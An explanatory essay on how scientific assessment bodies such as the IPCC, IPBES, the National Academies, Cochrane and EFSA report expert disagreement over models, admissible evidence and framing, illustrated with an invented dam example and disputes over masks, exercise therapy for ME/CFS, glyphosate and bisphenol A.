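# How expert assessment bodies report disagreement about which model of a problem is right

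## Disagreement about numbers and disagreement about the model

An assessment body is an organisation that brings experts together to judge and summarise existing research for decision makers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this for climate science, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does it for biodiversity and ecosystems. In the United States, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine appoint committees on questions from vaccine safety to the Hubble telescope. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, health workers and patients, reviews the evidence on medical treatments. Ministers, regulators and doctors rely on these bodies because they cannot read the literature themselves, and they usually want one answer.

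Experts often disagree in several ways. When they differ only over a number, a panel has good tools. It can publish a range or combine the estimates by a formula, which analysts call pooling. Panels have weaker tools when experts disagree about how the thing being assessed works, which research counts, or what question the panel should ask. A minister learns little about such a dispute from a range of estimates, and experts sometimes give matching estimates but conflicting advice.

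A model here is any account of how causes lead to effects, with or without equations. In a parameter disagreement, experts accept the same model but differ over the value of a quantity in it. In a structural disagreement, experts answer the same question with different models. Framing disagreement is a wider class that includes structural disagreement, as well as disagreement over what counts as evidence or what the question is.

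Experts have a parameter disagreement if agreeing on every input would end it. Better measurement should then bring them together. If they would still disagree, more measurement of the same quantities will not settle the matter.

### Two engineers and a dam

Two hydrologists studying an earth dam above a town both expect it to fail when a flood pours over the top. They disagree only about how often a large enough flood comes. One thinks once in 100 years, and the other thinks once in 400. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 1 in 160 a year, which is a reasonable summary because both hydrologists want a higher dam and differ only over how urgently the town needs it.

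Suppose two engineers each put the dam's chance of failure at 1 in 200 a year. The flood engineer expects any failure to come from water flowing over the top and wants the wall raised. The seepage engineer expects it to come from water working its way underneath and carrying soil with it until the foundation gives way. A higher wall would let the reservoir stand higher, and the extra pressure would push more water through the ground, so the seepage engineer thinks raising the wall would make the dam more dangerous. A reader who sees only the average of their estimates, 1 in 200, would think the engineers agreed.

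Their disagreement becomes clear when someone asks each of them what would happen after the repair. The figures below are yearly chances of failure. Both the dam and the figures are invented.

| Option | Flood engineer | Seepage engineer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dam alone | 5 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
| Raise the wall | 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
| Seal the foundation | 5 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

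Going by the averages, raising the wall makes no difference, which neither engineer believes. Sealing the foundation looks best, but only because a plain average gives the two models equal weight, and nobody has argued that they deserve it. Let *w* be the probability that the flood engineer has the right model. The chance of failure, in thousandths, is then 9 − 8*w* after raising the wall and 1 + 4*w* after sealing the foundation. Raising the wall is better if *w* is above two-thirds, and sealing is better if it is below. The town's decision therefore depends on *w*, and the two estimates of 1 in 200 contain no information about it. Matching estimates may even do some harm, because a panel that believes it agrees has little reason to install pressure gauges under the dam, which could show whether water is moving through the foundation.

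The engineers would still disagree if they had the same flood records, soil samples and reservoir levels, because the flood engineer's model doesn't use soil samples and the seepage engineer's model makes little use of flood records.

This test depends on what counts as an input. An analyst could build a larger model that contains both ways of failing, with *w* as one of its quantities, which would turn the structural disagreement into a parameter disagreement. This is probably the right approach for the dam, since both engineers would accept that dams can fail either way. But it works only when the experts accept the larger model as a fair statement of both views. For this test, then, an "input" is a quantity in a model that everyone in the dispute accepts. If the experts share no such model, they have no common calculation in which to use the agreed numbers.

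The same loss occurs without any numbers. Dang (2023) argues in *Minority Reports* that when scientists lack a consensus and report the majority view instead, they can obscure the underlying justifications and lines of evidence, which may conflict. Three members of a five-person panel might vote to repair the dam, two because of the wall and one because of the foundation.

### Model, evidence, question, and values

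The dam engineers disagree about the model, but experts who share a model can still disagree about which evidence to admit. Most Cochrane reviews concentrate on randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) call these trials the most robust design for comparing treatments, but they accept other kinds of study where trials are unlikely to answer the question, as with rare side effects. Two reviewers could interpret every study of a drug in the same way and still report different harms because one includes hospital records and the other uses only trials.

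Assessment bodies also differ in which sources they allow. Under the rules of the IPCC (2013), authors give priority to peer-reviewed work, may use government and industry reports if they check the quality, and may not use blogs, social media or broadcasts. Under IPBES's *Procedures for the preparation of Platform deliverables*, authors may also use indigenous and local knowledge that no journal has published, provided they justify including it and make it available to reviewers. Two panels that reason equally well could therefore reach different conclusions about the same fishery because only one considered the fishers' own knowledge.

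Experts and their sponsors can also disagree about what question to ask. In 2021 the member governments of IPBES met to settle the scope of two future assessments, including a "nexus" study of the links between biodiversity and problems such as food, water and health. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, which follows environmental negotiations, reported that proposals were "diametrically opposed" on some issues. Delegates disagreed about how the nexus study should address climate change and energy, and about how to incorporate different world views and forms of knowledge. Research findings could not have settled these disagreements, because the delegates were still deciding what to study. They reached agreement partly by adding general paragraphs about considering different world views and knowledge systems.

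Disagreement over values differs from all three. Suppose two engineers both expected water over the top and agreed on what each repair would achieve, but gave different advice because one of them would rather spend the money on a clinic. Since they agree on every input, the test alone cannot distinguish their dispute from a framing disagreement. Asking each of them what they expect to happen under each option can. People who differ only in their values will give the same forecasts. The flood engineer and the seepage engineer give opposite forecasts, and reviewers who admit different evidence may do so too. Experts who differ over the question forecast different things, and each may accept the other's forecast as correct for the question it answers.

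The boundary is less clear in practice, since people often favour a question because of what they care about. A delegate who wants a biodiversity assessment to cover energy may hold a view about how nature works, a view about what governments should do, or both.

Assessment bodies already have rules about values. The IPCC requires its summaries to be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". The current principles of the National Academies commit it to avoiding projects that would require it to make value judgements. When a committee bases a conclusion mainly on such judgements, the National Academies' reviewers check that it acknowledges this and gives adequate reasons. These rules help little with a framing disagreement, because the two dam engineers could have the same values and still give opposite advice.

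### Four assessment bodies

When experts disagree about the framing, it matters who chose the question and whether a member who rejects the agreed answer can publish their dissent. The four bodies differ on both points.

| Body | What it produces | Who sets the question | Who signs | Can a member publish a disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPBES | Assessments of biodiversity and what people gain from it, each with a summary for policymakers | Governments, which approve the scope in plenary | Named authors for the chapters; governments approve the summary by consensus | Through the shared text: authors should set out disparate views and discuss minority opinions |
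| National Academies | Consensus study reports by committees of about 10 to 20 volunteers | Staff and board members, with the sponsor | The whole committee, as "author of record" | Yes: each member may issue a dissenting opinion |
| Cochrane | Systematic reviews of health and social care research | The author team, whose proposal topic experts assess | The named authors | No procedure in the planning guide for authors; readers can submit comments after publication |
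| IPCC | Assessments of climate science, each with a summary for policymakers | Governments, which agree the scope and outline | Named authors for the chapters; governments approve the summary line by line | Through the shared text: lead authors must record valid views outside the consensus |

IPBES took many of its rules from the IPCC, so the two work in much the same way. Governments agree on the scope, and experts then write chapters that run to hundreds of pages. Governments accept the chapters as a whole but go line by line through the summary for policymakers, which ministers are more likely to read. A minority view can therefore have a paragraph in a chapter and be left out of the summary.

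People disagree about how much governments' politics affect the summaries. Sir John Houghton, a member of the IPCC's Bureau, wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed the wording for political or ideological reasons. Social scientists have increasingly challenged that view, according to *Governmental Approval*, a chapter on how the IPCC approves its reports.

Consensus in these plenaries is weaker than unanimity. For *Accommodating consensus and diversity in environmental knowledge production*, Montana (2017) interviewed IPBES experts and administrators and sat in on their meetings. He explains that the plenary follows United Nations tradition, under which consensus means the absence of formal objections. A delegation that has doubts but keeps quiet counts as part of the consensus. Under an IPCC principle reprinted by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016), governments that cannot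 reach consensus on a report must explain their differing views and, on request, record them.

The IPCC also requires lead authors to record views that are scientifically or technically valid but that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Review editors, who check that authors deal properly with comments on the drafts, must ensure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain. These rules protect minority views less than they seem to, because the lead authors decide which views are valid and write the description. A scientist in the minority therefore depends on colleagues in the majority to present the case well.

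Members of a National Academies committee have more independence in this respect. Under the Academies' guides for committee members, which the Environmental Protection Agency reprinted in *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), members are to serve as individual experts and not as representatives of any organisation. A member who disagrees with the others has the right to issue a dissenting opinion, which has no close counterpart in the procedures of the other three bodies. Members can use this right more easily to dispute the committee's answer than to dispute the question it was given. Staff, board members and the sponsor agree the question before the committee exists and use it to decide what expertise and which perspectives the committee needs, so an expert who thinks the question is misconceived may never be invited.

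Cochrane lets researchers choose the question for a review, and topic experts check that the scope is appropriate and that the review would not duplicate an existing one. *Planning a Cochrane Review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024) advises teams to combine clinical and methodological expertise and to seek the views of patients and clinicians, but it describes no way for one author to dissent from the others. Presumably an author who cannot accept the conclusions leaves the team. Under Cochrane's *Comments on published articles*, readers can submit comments at any time after publication, and the review's authors remain accountable for making sure that someone investigates and resolves the questions. Because of the check against duplication, two groups that would admit different evidence on the same treatment may find it hard to publish rival Cochrane reviews, so the group that proposes first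 has a good chance of deciding which evidence is admitted.

Assessment bodies and risk analysts use five main methods when experts disagree about how to frame a problem. They can fix the question and the admissible evidence in advance, as the National Academies do with a statement of task (the written question a committee must answer) and Cochrane does with a protocol (the published plan for a review). They can set out a typology, a list or table of categories that lets one agreed document include several viewpoints, as IPBES often does. They can publish a dissent, a signed statement by a panel member who does not accept some or all of the report. They can give each finding a confidence rating, a standard phrase such as "low confidence" that grades how well the evidence supports it. Or they can draw a logic tree, a diagram that gives each rival model or value its own weighted branch, and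 use the weights to combine the branches into one result.

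## Fixing the question and the admissible evidence in advance

Readers of a report rarely notice this method, because staff, sponsors or authors fix the question and the admissible evidence before the experts begin to deliberate. A panel that never has to consider a rival framing can write a clear and unanimous report, but people who hold that framing usually respond after publication with comments, complaints or a report of their own.

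### How a sponsor's request becomes a statement of task

A National Academies study starts when a sponsor, often a federal agency, wants advice. The sponsor settles the question, length and cost with staff and board members. In their 2012 guidance for sponsors, the National Academies put this step before anyone signs a contract. Staff then draft a prospectus, which a committee of the governing board must approve before the sponsor receives a formal proposal. According to the guide that EPA reprinted, this committee often changes the proposed task and occasionally turns a study down. So people outside the negotiation get one chance to object to the framing, before the Academies have appointed any of the experts who will write the report.

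The statement of task applies until the end of the study. Reviewers of the draft report check whether it fully addresses the task "without exceeding it", in the words of the National Academies. A committee that comes to think the question is wrong can make a substantive change to it only with internal approval and the agreement of every sponsor.

Suppose the town with the earth dam asks such a committee how much higher the wall should be. Staff would look for experts on floods and embankments. If a seepage engineer did get a seat, the committee could probably include a warning about seepage, since that bears on the height of the wall, but a chapter on sealing the foundation instead of raising the wall would exceed its task. The report would recommend a height, which might be correct for holding back a flood.

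These limits are useful because a sponsor needs an answer to the question it has to decide, and outsiders can check a report against a written task much more easily than against a vague one. But the limits put experts who reject the question at a disadvantage. The Academies will not revise a published report when the science changes, although they may commission a new study, so an expert who objects to the framing has to find a sponsor for a different study.

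### What a Cochrane protocol fixes

A Cochrane protocol goes further, because it fixes the admissible evidence as well as the question. The authors divide the question into population, intervention, comparison and outcomes. They then decide which study designs are eligible, where they will search, and how they will combine the results. Editors and peer reviewers check the plan, and Cochrane publishes it before the authors search for studies, decide which ones meet the rules, extract the data and calculate an average effect.

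Authors who have already seen the results could choose the outcome on which a favoured drug looks best, or find a reason to leave out an inconvenient trial. Publishing the protocol first guards against this because readers can see when the authors depart from it. But publication doesn't guard against bias in the protocol itself, where authors make choices based on what they already believe about the treatment and the disease. The table shows those choices for two reviews that caused long disputes.

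| Part of the question | Masks and other physical measures | Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People who might catch a respiratory virus, in any setting | Adults with the diagnosis, by any criteria, who were able to take part in exercise therapy |
| Intervention | Masks, hand-washing, distancing, screening at ports and similar measures | Exercise therapy |
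| Comparison | No measure, or a different measure | Any other treatment or control |
| Outcomes | Infections and unwanted effects | Fatigue, harms, pain, physical functioning, quality of life and several others |
| Study designs | Randomised trials | Randomised trials |

The second review excludes patients who are too ill to exercise (first row of the table), and the first review excludes every laboratory test of a mask (last row), although nothing in the table looks partisan.

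### Masks

In January 2023 Cochrane published an update of its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses, with the epidemiologist Tom Jefferson as lead author. According to Cochrane's summary, the review included 78 randomised trials. Eleven were new, and six of those took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

For masks in the community, the review compared groups that received masks with groups that did not. It reported a risk ratio, the infection rate in the mask group divided by the rate in the other group, so a figure below 1 favours masks. For laboratory-confirmed infections, the ratio was 1.01, from six trials with 13,919 people. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 1.42, so the result is compatible with anything from 28% fewer infections to 42% more. For illness that resembled flu or COVID-19, the ratio was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09), from nine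 trials with 276,917 people. The review concluded that the pooled trials "did not show a clear reduction" in infection. It also warned that most trials had a high or unclear risk of bias and that many participants had not worn their masks.

Many commentators took this to mean that masks don't work, and Jefferson encouraged them by telling the journalist Maryanne Demasi in February 2023 that there was no evidence masks made any difference. In March Karla Soares-Weiser, the editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, called this interpretation "inaccurate and misleading" in Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023). She explained that the review had examined whether *promoting* masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. The trials could not show whether wearing a mask protects the wearer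 or other people. In the trial with the most weight, 42.3% of people in the groups encouraged to wear masks wore them, compared with 13.3% in the other groups.

Suppose a mask cut its wearer's risk of infection by a third and did nothing for anyone else. At those rates of use, infections would fall by about 14% in the encouraged groups and about 4% in the others, giving a risk ratio of about 0.90, well inside the pooled interval of 0.84 to 1.09. If people in the other trials wore masks about as rarely, the pooled result cannot distinguish a fairly good mask from a useless one.

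A health minister deciding whether to hand out masks needs to know what happens when a government promotes them, including that most people don't wear them, whereas a nurse deciding whether to wear one needs to know what a mask does when worn. Jefferson and Soares-Weiser could agree on every figure in all 78 trials and still describe the finding differently, because they were answering different questions. The protocol did not prevent this because its stated aim, to assess the effectiveness of physical interventions, fits both questions.

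Soares-Weiser apologised for one sentence in the plain-language summary, which told readers that the authors were uncertain whether wearing masks helps, and said that Cochrane was asking the authors to change it. Jefferson, who had helped write the protocol in 2006 and worked on all five updates, objected in Trust the Evidence's *The Cochrane Editors' comments* that the editors were "throwing us under the bus" and trying to discredit the authors. In June 2024 Cochrane announced that it was no longer seeking the changes because they would not affect the scientific integrity of the text. The sentence is still in the review, so readers see the editor's different interpretation only if they also find the editor's statement.

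Other critics objected to the rule on evidence. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that Cochrane had treated a lack of conclusive trials as a lack of evidence. In *Masks and respirators for prevention of respiratory infections* (2024), Trisha Greenhalgh, Raina MacIntyre and colleagues considered evidence that the protocol had excluded, including laboratory studies of how well masks filter particles and observational studies of who became infected. They concluded that masks reduce transmission when people wear them correctly and consistently.

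There is a serious argument for each rule on evidence. A mask is a physical device, and engineers can measure what it stops without running a trial. But a filtration test on a dummy head can't show how people wear masks at home, and observational studies make masks look better than they are, because people who choose to wear them probably also avoid crowds. A rule that admits only trials avoids both problems but excludes the engineering measurements.

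The 2011 version of the same Cochrane review admitted case-control and other observational studies, and reported that masks and respirators had the most consistent support of all the measures. The 2020 update admitted only randomised trials, because there were now enough of them. Some of those trials were new, so the change of rule does not explain all of the change in the conclusion. But authors can revise the limits in a protocol, and a reader of the 2023 review would have to look up the older versions to learn that masks had once looked much better.

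### Exercise therapy for ME/CFS

The mask dispute was about the question and the evidence. In the dispute over exercise therapy for myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), the two sides also have different models of the illness. People with ME/CFS have lasting fatigue, pain, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. Most get worse after exertion, sometimes for days, a symptom called post-exertional malaise.

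In one account of ME/CFS, something such as an infection starts the illness, and patients then lose fitness and come to fear activity, which keeps them ill. Graded exercise therapy, in which a therapist helps the patient do a little more each week, should then break the cycle. In the other account, exertion itself triggers a harmful process that nobody yet understands, and steadily increasing activity pushes patients past a limit that training cannot raise. Some clinicians hold positions in between. Alastair Miller, a physician who has worked in British ME/CFS clinics, wrote in *The Guardian* in 2024 that the patients who recover best avoid both too much activity and too much rest, and that using behavioural therapy does not imply a belief that the illness is "all in the mind". The two main accounts still predict opposite results from the same treatment, as the two engineers did for the higher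 wall.

Cochrane's first review of the question, *Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome* (2004), admitted only randomised trials. The current version rests on eight trials with 1,518 participants, found by searches up to May 2014. Cochrane's *Exercise as treatment for adults with chronic fatigue syndrome* reports that at the end of treatment, people who had exercise therapy scored 3.4 points lower for fatigue, on a scale from 0 to 33, than people who had usual care or relaxation. The reviewers thought this effect probable but were uncertain whether it lasted.

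Critics disputed almost every row of the protocol. All eight trials had recruited patients under diagnostic criteria from the 1990s that do not require post-exertional malaise. The trials may therefore include many people who lack the symptom that makes exercise dangerous on the second account. The main outcome was also a problem, because patients rated their own fatigue and knew which treatment they were having. The review itself gave every trial a high risk of bias on this point. Science for ME's *Cochrane review of exercise therapy for CFS* records the critic Michiel Tack's argument that this lack of blinding explains the whole benefit. A patient who has spent weeks with a therapist explaining that exercise helps may well report less fatigue without being able to do any more.

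Robert Courtney, who became one of the review's most persistent critics, concentrated on how it had handled the data. In a comment submitted to Cochrane, *Query re use of post-hoc unpublished outcome data* (Courtney, 2016), he pointed out that the review gave the impression of using only outcomes that the original researchers had planned and published, and that this appeared to be untrue for one trial. A protocol is designed to make this kind of complaint possible, because it lets critics compare what reviewers did with what they had promised.

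The review had little evidence about harm. Only one trial, with 319 participants, provided data on serious adverse reactions in the comparison with usual care. The risk ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 6.97, so the treatment could have cut these reactions to a seventh or multiplied them by seven. The review could not include surveys in which patients reported getting worse after graded exercise, because they were not randomised trials.

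These objections arrived as public comments, and Sally Jackson, who studies argumentation, counted 20 in 15 threads on the four versions of the review since 2015. Jackson (2026), *A Normative Pragmatic Inquiry into the Volatility of Norms in Argumentation*, describes erratic replies. Lillebeth Larun, the lead author, answered at first. After a formal complaint about those answers, Cochrane's editors took over and told readers in an attached note that they were investigating. For a while nobody replied, and later Larun started answering again.

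In October 2019 the editors published an amended version that put more emphasis on the limits of the evidence. They conceded in the same announcement that the framing was out of date, and Soares-Weiser wrote that the review was "still based on a research question and a set of methods from 2002" (Cochrane, 2019). Cochrane promised a full update, beginning with the protocol, and an independent advisory group to help with the question, the methods and the findings. According to #MEAction, a patient organisation with a member in the group, it brought together patient organisations, clinicians and experts in review methods. So Cochrane had decided to negotiate the question and methods openly with the people who rejected them, which no standard procedure required.

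Hilda Bastian, a founding member of Cochrane, took charge of the advisory group for the review's update in February 2020. According to *2023 Open Letter, complaints, petition updates regarding Cochrane* (2024), the patient forum Science for ME's record of its campaign against the review, the writing team submitted a draft protocol in February 2023, but the advisory group never received it for comment. In December 2024 Cochrane announced in *Update on 'Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome'* that the update would not proceed, citing "insufficient new research in the field" and a lack of resources.

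The public health researcher David Tuller (2025) replied in a letter to the editor-in-chief that new research had never been the reason for the update. Cochrane had promised it because the published review was inadequate, partly on the question of harm. This objection seems right, because the 2019 statement was about an old question and old definitions, and a shortage of new trials is no reason to keep an old question. The shortage was not obvious either. Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative efficacy of various exercise therapies for chronic fatigue syndrome*, found 25 randomised trials, and Kirsh, Chang and colleagues, in *The benefits and harms of physical activity for patients*, found 19 in a search that ended in July 2024. Those teams had different eligibility rules, so not all of the extra trials are recent, but both found far more than eight. The lack of resources is harder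 to judge from outside. Bastian (2025), in *Six Months Later*, confirms that the project lost its main staff member in 2022, but adds that Cochrane signed a contract in early 2024 for Bastian to take on more of the work, and that a plan for finishing was ready by mid-2024.

The remaining dispute was over the editorial note, the short text that editors attach to a review to explain its status. The advisory group had asked for a note saying that the review was out of date and should not guide treatment. In December 2024, Cochrane instead attached a note that stood by the decision to publish, and gave the unchanged review a new citation dated 2024. Under Cochrane's policies, as copied out by a member of the Science for ME forum, a review counts as updated only if the authors have searched for new studies. When the forum complained, Cochrane replied that the new citation made its decision easier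 to find and was within its "operational discretion". It rejected the forum's appeals in April 2025.

Since March 2025 the note on *Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome* (2024) has been purely factual. It gives the publication year as 2019 and the last search date as 9 May 2014, and it records that Cochrane has discontinued the pilot project. Readers can tell from this that the evidence is old, but they have to follow a link to the 2019 statement to learn that Cochrane's editor-in-chief once considered the question itself out of date.

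Cochrane's rules also made the review hard to withdraw. Until July 2019 Cochrane could withdraw a review because it no longer represented the best evidence. Now the grounds are serious error, misconduct, a serious conflict of interest, or reliance on a study that its journal has retracted. Campaigners argued that the review's conclusions could harm patients, which counts as serious error. A Cochrane spokesperson said that no withdrawal request had met the criteria (Retraction Watch, *Thousands demand withdrawal of review article recommending exercise therapy*, 2025). Whether the campaigners' request should have met them depends on which evidence of harm counts, so applying the withdrawal rule requires settling the same dispute over admissible evidence.

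Jackson finds two standards of correctness in the comment threads. Under the first, a claim is sound if the right kind of study supports it, and under the second, a review is sound if doctors and patients can use it to make good decisions. Larun applied the first when replying to the advisory group in 2025, writing that nothing published since 2014 would change the conclusions and that no randomised trial had shown harm. Bastian applied the second, under which a treatment with uncertain harms and a modest benefit is a poor basis for advice. More trials of the same kind would not have resolved their disagreement, because Bastian's case did not depend on disputing the measured effect on fatigue.

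By then the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, had published a rival report. NICE had recommended graded exercise in 2007 but advised against it in 2021. Three clinicians resigned from the guideline committee in protest, according to The Medical Republic's *Cochrane cancels chronic fatigue review five years in*, so the new framing also excluded a minority. Larun accused NICE of failing to adhere to science. The newest reviews also differ. Liao and colleagues found that graded exercise reduced fatigue by about seven points in the short term compared with being on a waiting list, while Kirsh and colleagues started from the concern that exertion harms these patients.

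In September 2026 Cochrane still dated the review 2024 on its website and told readers that treatment guidelines recommend exercise therapy. Two members of the disbanded writing team, Mary Dimmock and Todd Davenport, have published the draft protocol themselves and asked for public comments. Soares-Weiser, who promised the update in 2019, is now Cochrane's chief executive. There may be less room for such disputes in future, since Bastian reports that from mid-2023 Cochrane has let a review's authors decide whether to answer criticism. Bastian is a party to the quarrel, but if this account is accurate, people who reject a protocol now have to address their objections to the people who wrote it.

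### Glyphosate

Cochrane had to deal with both sides within one organisation. When two organisations frame a problem differently in advance, both can publish, and readers have to work out why they disagree. This happened with glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, in 2015.

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its working group of 17 experts found limited evidence that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, in people. They also found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals and strong evidence that it can damage DNA. In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food and pesticides, concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans".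 Experts from all but one of the participating member states agreed.

The usual explanation for the different conclusions on glyphosate is that IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause harm under some circumstances, while EFSA assesses risk, the chance that it will cause harm at the doses people actually encounter. On this explanation the two agencies did not contradict each other, since glyphosate might be able to cause cancer and still be harmless in the amounts found in bread.

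The explanation does describe the two organisations' jobs. IARC does not estimate how many cancers a given exposure would cause, while EFSA went on to set a safe daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The explanation also fits the conclusion of a joint expert meeting of the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization, which found in May 2016 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to people *through their diet*. That conclusion is compatible with IARC's finding.

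The distinction between hazard and risk does not explain EFSA's finding, because EFSA denied the hazard itself. If the agencies had differed only in that way, EFSA would have accepted that glyphosate can cause cancer and added that people swallow too little of it to matter. EFSA also found that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen under the EU's rules for labelling chemicals, which classify substances by hazard. Both agencies had answered the same question about hazard, and their answers conflicted.

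Their rules on evidence explain more. IARC's working groups use studies that are published or otherwise publicly available, so that outsiders can check them. EU law makes manufacturers pay for safety studies and submit them to EFSA, and much of EFSA's evidence on glyphosate consisted of company studies that outsiders could not read in full. IARC could not properly evaluate several long-term animal studies because only summaries were public. EFSA had the full reports, but others had to trust its reading of them. In 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that EFSA had been wrong to withhold parts of the cancer studies.

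The agencies also assessed different things under the name "glyphosate". Farmers spray, and are exposed to, products that combine glyphosate with other ingredients, some of which help it enter the plant. IARC considered studies of these products as well as studies of pure glyphosate. EFSA's task was to assess the active ingredient, while national authorities approve the products. Some studies had found DNA damage from the products, and EFSA thought the other ingredients might be responsible.

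Even where both agencies had the same data, they used different tests. One example is a mouse study from 1983 that the manufacturer, Monsanto, had submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency. A second examination of the tissue gave these counts of a rare kidney cancer in male mice:

| Glyphosate in the feed (parts per million) | Male mice | Mice with kidney carcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0 |
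| 1,000 | 49 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 50 | 2 |

One way to analyse these figures is to compare each dose with the untreated mice. Two cancers in 50 mice against none in 49 could easily be chance. If the treatment did nothing, and two of those 99 mice were going to develop the cancer anyway, both would be in the treated group about one time in four. Another way is to test whether cancers become more common as the dose rises across all four groups. A standard trend test gives a probability of about 0.037 that chance alone would produce a rise this steep, below the conventional limit of 0.05. IARC's experts relied on the trend. The European assessors at first relied on comparisons between pairs of groups. When they considered trends, they gave them little weight because the increases appeared at very high doses and the other mouse studies did not show them consistently.

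In 2016, the toxicologist Christopher Portier and more than 90 other scientists published an article arguing that EFSA had explained away positive results in animals one by one. Portier had attended the IARC meeting as an invited specialist, and a US law firm involved in glyphosate litigation had hired him soon afterwards, in March 2015, as the article disclosed. Manufacturers had paid for much of EFSA's evidence, so neither side's sources were free of interests. EFSA replied that the isolated positive results were unconvincing because it had a larger set of studies.

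The agencies were surprisingly close on the human studies, with IARC calling the evidence limited and EFSA calling it very limited. They disagreed mainly about the animal studies and the evidence of DNA damage, where they had admitted different studies and counted them differently. The public saw two confident conclusions and an explanation about sharks and aquariums. This hid the disagreement, which better-designed animal studies or an agreed statistical test might have reduced.

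### The European duty to explain a disagreement

Article 30 of EU Regulation 178/2002, the law that created EFSA, requires the authority to watch for differences between its opinions and those of bodies with similar tasks. When it finds one, it must contact the other body to make sure that both have all the relevant information and to identify the points in dispute. If the disagreement is substantive and the other body is an EU agency, one of the European Commission's scientific committees or a national authority in a member state, the two must either resolve it or publish a joint document that clarifies the contentious scientific issues and identifies the uncertainties in the data.

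This stronger duty did not cover glyphosate, because IARC belongs to the World Health Organization. The European Chemicals Agency might have triggered the duty, but in 2017 its committee also decided against classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. The two European agencies agreed, so EU law required no joint document on the disagreement that the public was arguing about.

The duty did apply to bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and the linings of food cans. In 2017 EFSA published a protocol that fixed in advance how its new assessment would select and weigh studies. In April 2023 it cut the tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk, from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, a 20,000-fold reduction. EFSA concluded that many Europeans were consuming far more than the new limit.

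The European Medicines Agency and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment both disagreed with EFSA, which published a joint document with each of them. The German institute proposed a limit of 200 nanograms per kilogram, a thousand times higher than EFSA's. An ordinary summary might have reported a range from 0.2 to 200 nanograms, leading readers to think the agencies had measured the same thing with different precision.

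The joint documents show where the three agencies disagreed. EFSA based its limit on mice exposed to bisphenol A, in which a type of immune cell became more common in the spleen. Its panel treated this change as an early step towards harm, such as allergic inflammation, and therefore as a sound basis for a protective limit. The other two agencies replied that nobody had shown that this change in mice leads to disease in animals or people. The German institute preferred to calculate its limit from effects on sperm. Whether the immune change leads to disease is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change the view of someone in the dispute. A study that followed the change through to disease, or looked for disease and found none, would give all three agencies a reason to reconsider.

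The documents did not resolve the agencies' disagreement. In December 2024 the Commission banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food, without waiting for the agencies to agree. By then, the public could read the agencies' shared account of why their limits differed by a factor of a thousand.

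## Listing viewpoints side by side at IPBES

EFSA and the two agencies that disagreed with it each kept their own limit for bisphenol A, but IPBES has to produce a single text that its member governments will accept. Representatives of 150 governments attended its plenary session in Manchester in February 2026, according to CIEEM's *IPBES-12* (2026), a bulletin from a professional body for ecologists. Many of the disagreements among IPBES experts are about what nature is and why it matters, and a joint document on data could not settle them. IPBES often deals with these disagreements by listing the views in a typology.

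### How an argument becomes a table

Montana followed this process from December 2013 to February 2016, through 17 interviews, five IPBES meetings and four months with the secretariat. The plenary's consensus rule did not apply to the expert groups, so each group worked out its own way of deciding, but all of them had products to finish by a deadline. Montana calls the point at which a group stops arguing "closure" and describes three parts to it. Members negotiate, come to treat the result as a collective decision, and record it as a text, table or image.

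Closure does not require everyone to agree. One expert told Montana that nobody signs off a draft "unless you are happy with the content". Another got the impression at an early author meeting that a few people were driving the work while others were "just running along".

The clearest example is an assessment of the models and scenarios that researchers use to study biodiversity, which involved more than 80 experts. At a meeting in March 2015, one of the senior authors complained that "we all have a different idea about what a model is" and thought the group needed a definition from above, though probably none of them would like it. Another author suggested writing a typology of models instead. The report that governments adopted in early 2016 contained numerous typologies, set out as tables of examples. One of its co-chairs told the plenary that agreeing on the typology had still taken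 "a lot of pain and a lot of work".

A list suited this dispute because the authors disagreed about what the word "model" means. A researcher who uses it for equations and another who uses it for the structured judgement of experienced people can both find their work on the list without giving up a belief about nature.

The two dam engineers could just as easily agree to a panel's table of the ways earth dams fail, with one row for water going over the top and another for water passing underneath. The town would still not know which kind of failure to expect or whether to raise the wall.

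### The conceptual framework

IPBES applied the method to its own foundations in 2013, when the plenary approved a conceptual framework for all its assessments. The framework is a diagram of boxes and arrows linking nature, what people get from it, their quality of life, and the institutions and pressures that change nature. Colours show which words come from science and which come from other knowledge systems, meaning the bodies of knowledge, practice and belief of indigenous peoples and others. Three of the boxes look like this:

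| Box | Terms from science | Terms from other knowledge systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Biodiversity and ecosystems | Mother Earth, systems of life |
| Nature's benefits to people | Ecosystem goods and services | Nature's gifts |
| Good quality of life | Human well-being | Living in harmony with nature |

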